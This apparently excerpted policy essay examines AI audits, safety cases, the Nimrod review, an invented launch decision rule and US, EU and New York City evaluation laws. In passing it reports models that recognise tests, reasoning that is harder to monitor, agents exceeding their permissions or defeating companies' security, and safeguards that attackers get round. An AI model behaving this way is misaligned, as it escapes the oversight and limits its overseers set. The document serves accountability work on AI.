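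The levels grade how deep an audit goes, so even a high-level audit can find that a company behaves badly. A company could exploit this by advertising its AAL-2 audit without mentioning the findings. It could also buy a deep audit of a minor product, or schedule a yearly audit for just after a major launch. A board can prevent some of this by requiring every public mention of an audit to state the audit's level, scope, date and main conclusion.

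Higher levels also need time and skilled people, and few organisations are qualified. The methods are immature too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Anka Reuel, an evaluation researcher at Stanford, who says results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents: "It's a mess." More access cannot make a poor test accurate, so auditors should report their confidence in a result separately from how deeply they looked.

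### Safety cases

Even a company with good tests and honest auditors has to explain why the results justify a launch. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

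A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not help amateurs make biological weapons", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. A company might claim that the model lacks the ability to help, or that its safeguards block such requests and attackers cannot easily get round them. The company then has to give evidence for each claim and address any evidence against it.

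A safety case can expose a weak claim that a list of test scores would hide. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning was harder to monitor. It did so partly because alignment tests suggested that the model respected limits better than its predecessor. In a safety case, OpenAI would have had to state that claim and present the British institute's contrary finding beside it. Readers could then have judged whether OpenAI had answered the finding.

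In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new abilities bring new and complex behaviour.

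OpenAI proposes that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time. It also proposes that developers track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition that would block further work. Under the proposals, the managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but also to overstate the safety case.

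Mowshowitz calls the full proposal a good list of aspirations, but doubts that completing every item would show that a sufficiently advanced model was safe. He would give vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff as well as senior managers. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if safeguards prevented it. This would give the company earlier warnings but more false alarms to investigate.

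The September guidelines cover training but not the use or release of a finished model. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, alongside the safety reviews it requires before internal use and public release. These reviews could stop a launch, but outsiders will need to see some of them to judge whether they contain a real argument or just a formal approval.

### The Nimrod safety case

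On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The defence company BAE Systems had largely prepared the aircraft's safety case for Britain's Ministry of Defence over the previous few years. The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find out how the safety case had missed the danger, and he published the *Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

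The fire probably started when fuel leaked onto a very hot air pipe. The design flaws were decades old, and Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found them and prevented the accident. But the people who prepared the actual safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork to document that conclusion. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear when it presented the work as finished.

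Two further checks failed. The ministry's project team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, its independent adviser, signed off without reading them. Neither they nor the safety case's author had properly examined the danger.

Haddon-Cave recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness, which the government set up in 2010. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written by people who knew the aircraft rather than by outside contractors.

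An AI developer that says its last model caused no disaster makes an argument similar to "safe anyway", but with a much shorter record and a product that changes every few months. A board can guard against this by asking for a list of unresolved dangers on the first page and paying someone to argue that the model is unsafe. Everyone who signs should state which parts they read and checked. These precautions add work and can become routine themselves, especially if the person hired to argue against the launch knows nobody expects the argument to succeed.

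### A decision rule for an invented model

Suppose the company behind the hypothetical 14 May launch tries again a year later with a new model, Heron 3. This time, its chief executive, its head of safety and the chair of the board's safety committee sign the following rule before testing. The limits of four failures in 1,000 come from the earlier calculation. For biology, the company measures how long experts need to defeat the safeguards, because a determined attacker can keep trying.

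| Date (2027) | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Chief executive, head of safety, committee chair | Sign this rule and send a copy to the outside evaluator |
| 5 April | Research director | Delivers the final model and its tools, in one version with safeguards and another that almost never refuses |
| 5–30 April | Head of safety and outside evaluator | Test the model for 20 working days |
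| 5 May | Head of safety and outside evaluator | Send their reports to the committee and the chief executive at the same time |
| 7 May | Every reviewer | Files a written recommendation, including any objections |
| 10 May | Safety committee | Decides whether the results meet the limits below |
| 14 May | Chief executive | May launch if the committee has agreed |
| 11 June | Head of safety | Publishes the results, even if Heron 3 has not launched |

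| Test | Full launch | Restricted release | No launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations out of 1,000 long ones with simulated suicidal users | 0–4 | 5–14: business customers only, with no public chatbot | 15 or more |
| Agent tasks out of 1,000 in which the model exceeds its permission | 0–4 | 5–14: no agent tools | 15 or more |
| Methods found in 400 hours of expert attacks that unlock most forbidden biology answers | 0 | 1: approved organisations only | 2 or more |

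The company applies the strictest outcome from any test, and combines the restrictions if more than one applies. These conditions also hold:

- For each working day that the model or the testers' access is late, every later date except publication moves by one working day.
- If testers cannot finish or interpret a test, the company may not launch in full.
- Testers log every run and may repeat one only after an equipment fault or a change to the model. If engineers change the model, testers get at least 10 more working days to repeat the affected tests.
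- The head of safety can delay the launch alone for up to 10 working days. Only the committee can extend or cancel that delay, or dismiss the head of safety.
- The committee cannot change the limits after 5 April. It can depart from them only by a unanimous written decision, which it publishes before the launch.
- Nobody may promise customers or investors a launch date before 10 May. If the committee refuses the launch, the company keeps selling Heron 2.

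## Laws that require or reward outside evaluation

The company in the Heron 3 example wrote its own decision rule, which a later board could scrap. A law is harder to abandon. Legislators can forbid a launch until an outsider has tested the model, so that the result could affect the launch decision. They can also reward a company for having had an evaluation, whether or not anyone acted on the findings. The company then gets an easier defence in court and launches as planned.

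The table compares six arrangements on the features that determine which of these outcomes is likely. New York City's law covers hiring software, not frontier models, but it has been in force long enough to show how companies respond to required audits.

| Law or agreement | Who must have an evaluation | When | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | What becomes public | What follows a failure | Legal benefit of a pass |
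|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, early version | Nobody | Before the injury in dispute | The developer picks a state-approved private body | Certifiers' yearly reports to the state | The certifier can withdraw its certificate | The court presumes reasonable care |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, as enacted | Nobody | No set time | The company, but pay cannot depend on the result | Auditors' methods and funding | Nothing automatic | The audit is relevant evidence |
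| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Every year | The developer | A summary of the findings | The state can read the full report | Evidence of compliance |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Before release, with exceptions | Usually the developer | Summaries, where needed | The developer must reduce the risk or hold the model back | Help in showing compliance with the AI Act |
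| White House accord | Six companies, by promise | No enforceable date | The companies | No enforceable duty | No legal penalty | None |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Within the year before use | The employer or its supplier | A summary of the results | Nothing, since there is no pass mark | Permission to use the tool |

### California's SB 813: what became of the shield

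An early version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 offered developers legal protection for certified AI models, according to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify the models. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the court would have applied a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, meaning it would have treated this as true until the other side produced enough evidence against it. People who sue for negligence already have to prove carelessness, so the extra protection would have depended on how much more evidence judges demanded.

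A strong liability shield can make developers prefer a lenient certifier. Suppose the developer of the model with a 10% chance of being dangerous would owe 5 for the harm from a dangerous launch, but only 0.2 if the model had a certificate. The developer gains 0.88 on average with a certifier that passes every model, but 0.851 with one that runs the full test, because the test also fails some safe models. If a certified developer still owed 1, the strict certifier would be the better choice, with an average gain of 0.835 compared with 0.80 for the lenient one. The bill included some protection against this, since the attorney general would have written conflict-of-interest rules and certifiers could have withdrawn certificates.

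The bill no longer included the presumption by June 2026. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a version that would have created a seven-member state commission to write standards for auditing AI. McNerney then agreed to several amendments in response to comments from interested groups. One added a sentence about lawsuits that was much weaker than the presumption, and it stayed in the bill when legislators later removed the commission.

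Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which does not require an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI model in California. The state will instead designate "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

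An audit can therefore still reduce a company's liability, but the law does not guarantee it. The company can present the audit to the jury, which can still find the company careless. Courts already accept testing as evidence of care under general negligence law, so the sentence may add little. It also does not specify which side the audit helps, so an injured person could use an audit that found a danger before the launch.

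The wording makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant but doesn't mention what the auditor found, so a company might try to cite the existence of an audit alone, though its opponents would ask for the report. The audit must also follow a standard "identified under this chapter", but the final law no longer requires the state to write safety standards. State officials only have to identify and consider existing ones when they decide which auditors qualify. Until they publish their criteria, a company cannot know which audits count.

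A legal summary on Mondaq tells companies that an audit "can help mitigate legal liability", but adds that the exact meaning of the sentence is unclear. This reading is reasonable if "can" means only that an audit might help. A company that commissions an audit for this reason gains an argument to use in its defense, but it can still be held liable.

### What AB 1405 demands of auditors

SB 813's companion, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may fall outside that definition, so some evaluators named in system cards might not have to register.

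The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets these rules on independence:

- An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest.
- An auditor may not assess its own earlier work for the company.
- Individuals may not seek or accept employment with the company while they are working on its audit.
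- An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

Legislators weakened the rule on employment as the bill advanced. An earlier version barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. Under the final version, an auditor can start negotiating a job with the company the day after the audit ends, and may already hope for one during the audit. The rule on business interests is more demanding. Faculty's owner, Accenture, runs a joint business group with Anthropic. If Faculty's embedded work at Anthropic counted as a covered audit, Faculty would have to explain why that group does not impair its independence.

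Neither law changes who chooses the auditor. SB 813 lets verification organisations accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. But an auditor can still lose future work by reporting bad news, as auditors could in Gujarat.

AB 1405 has stronger requirements for the auditor's report. The report must include the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them, and suggest remedies for each deficiency where appropriate. It must also state whether the company followed its own safety standards, if the audit covers them. The auditor has to list anything within the scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it received, so a board that read the report would learn if the auditor had run out of time.

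However, AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give this report to the company, and doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The company could announce that a registered auditor had examined its controls and withhold the list of gaps, as long as the announcement didn't break SB 53's ban on false statements or consumer law. The auditor must keep the report and its evidence for at least ten years, so an injured person's lawyers may be able to obtain them later.

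### The case for building auditors first

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that industry cannot be expected to "grade its own homework". The headline overstates what she achieved, since SB 813 still allows companies to evaluate themselves.

Her supporters can reply that California had repeatedly failed to require audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several bills that either lost their audit requirements before passing or did not become law. One of them, SB 53, would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an earlier committee analysis. Business groups had objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no settled standards.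 The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how. On this view, legislators had to create qualified auditors before they could require anyone to use them, but SB 813 does not oblige the state to require audits later.

The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported both bills, made much the same case. It also favored the proposed commission because experts could update technical standards faster than legislators could amend a statute. The trade association TechNet feared that states would adopt incompatible standards. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every industry that uses AI, and asked whether their standards would be advisory or binding. Legislators later dropped the commission and its standards, which removed much of the basis for these objections.

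OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the laws before Newsom signed them, according to an Axios report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). Their support probably reflects how little the laws demand of developers. But in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stricter rules. He wanted mandatory outside tests of the most powerful models, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any that failed. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would let evaluators publish their concerns with few restrictions, and suggests government or pooled funding to keep them independent of any one developer. Such a law would let an evaluation stop a launch, which SB 813 does not.

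### Order N-9-26 and the November recommendations

Newsom went further nine days after signing the two laws by issuing the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, as well as AI agents that defeated companies' security. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that two years earlier he had vetoed a tougher bill that included an emergency shut-off.

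The order mostly moved deadlines. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that officials must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required, and finish the main work on the register of auditors by 1 December 2027. The order does not require any developer to accept an evaluation. It asked for advice by 16 November on whether the law should place verification organisations inside developers' offices, have outsiders check the safety documents developers already file, and require a tested "kill switch".

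Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which carries the governor's announcement of 18 November, describes advice from a panel of four experts. The panel wants the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also wants the state to have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

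The panel's advice on auditor independence may matter more for safety-washing. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel recommends licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those that lose their independence, but it asks the state only to consider having officials assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Having the state assign auditors would remove some of that pressure, and is the closest of these proposals to the Gujarat experiment.

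The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so it would not by itself stop a launch after a bad test. To stop such a launch, legislators would have to specify what a developer must do when a model fails. The recommendations also cover only catastrophic risks, so they would exclude tests of how a chatbot treats suicidal users, the subject of *Raine*. The panel argues, however, that qualified auditors could later assess other harms.

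None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". His promise doesn't make clear whether he also wants mandatory testing. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the panel's work on independent evaluation.

### Illinois: a yearly check on promises

Illinois went further than California by requiring audits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law, SB 315, in July. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law requires developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. Each year they must also hire a third party to audit their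 compliance with the law, and give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary.

The auditor must report any material departure from the law's requirements and the reason for it, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose its own conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the report, and the developer must publish a summary. A company that skipped a promised safety review would therefore have a harder time keeping that private than under AB 1405.

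But the audit checks whether the company kept its promises and does not test a model. If a framework contained a decision rule like Heron 3's, the auditor could check specific dates and limits. Developers therefore have an incentive to write vaguer promises, which carry less risk of an embarrassing audit.

A yearly audit may also come too late. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November, so one annual report could cover several past launches. An audit can still affect the next launch if executives expect it to expose them. According to Ya Libnan, a Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. That is still longer than the gap between the two OpenAI releases. Anthropic supports the bill, and OpenAI has supported a narrower version.

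### The European code: evaluation before release

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, ties evaluation to a model's launch. It explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, and its chapter on safety covers models capable enough to pose "systemic risk". Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still binds it.

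Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, then assess the model against that level. If the risk is too high, they must reduce it or keep the model off the market. This is a decision rule, but each developer sets its own limits and judges whether its model meets them.

Signatories also agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. The two main exceptions are for a model that is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, and for a developer that searched early enough but failed to find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the profession grow. The developer normally chooses the evaluator, as in California and Illinois.

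The developer must send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time it releases the model. It may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim version first. The report must explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable and include outside evaluators' reports where they exist. Officials do not approve the launch, and may first read the report when customers are already using the model. The public may get only a summary.

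However, the AI Act lets the Commission enforce the duties covered by the code, and set August 2026 as the starting date. The Commission can demand documents, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code and following its whole process helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but does not protect it from lawsuits by injured customers. Of the arrangements in the table, the code gives an evaluation the best chance of affecting a launch, although that still depends on executives taking seriously the limits they set themselves.

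### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for less. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. Under it, the companies would maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety. The Associated Press reported that Trump described this as companies agreeing to "self-police".

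An outside auditor and a board committee could be useful if a company gave them the powers that Heron 3's rule gives to its own committee. But a company could also appoint an auditor with a narrow scope, keep the report private and mention the accord in every announcement. Publicizing the accord would carry more legal risk than signing it, because a company that tells customers it follows the accord when it does not could face the same consumer laws as one that misdescribes its tests.

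Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal bill in June 2026 that would go further. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year, and a federal centre could refer problems to the attorney general. As in Illinois, developers would hire the auditors themselves.

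### New York City's hiring law: an audit duty in practice

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen candidates or choose whom to promote must have had an independent auditor check it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

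impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, as long as doing so does not break other laws against discrimination.

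For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such software, has decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

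Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided they did not have to publish. Some employers might also have stopped using biased software after a private audit, which would be a success but would not appear on any website.

The New York State Comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, 75% went to the wrong place.

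Illinois has avoided one of these weaknesses because its revenue threshold leaves developers less room to decide that the law does not apply to them. California's register is more vulnerable because AB 1405 allows officials to investigate an auditor after receiving a report of misconduct, so enforcement will depend on complaints, as it did in New York, where job seekers rarely knew enough to complain. The people best placed to notice a careless audit in California will often be the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation, and the company that paid for the audit.
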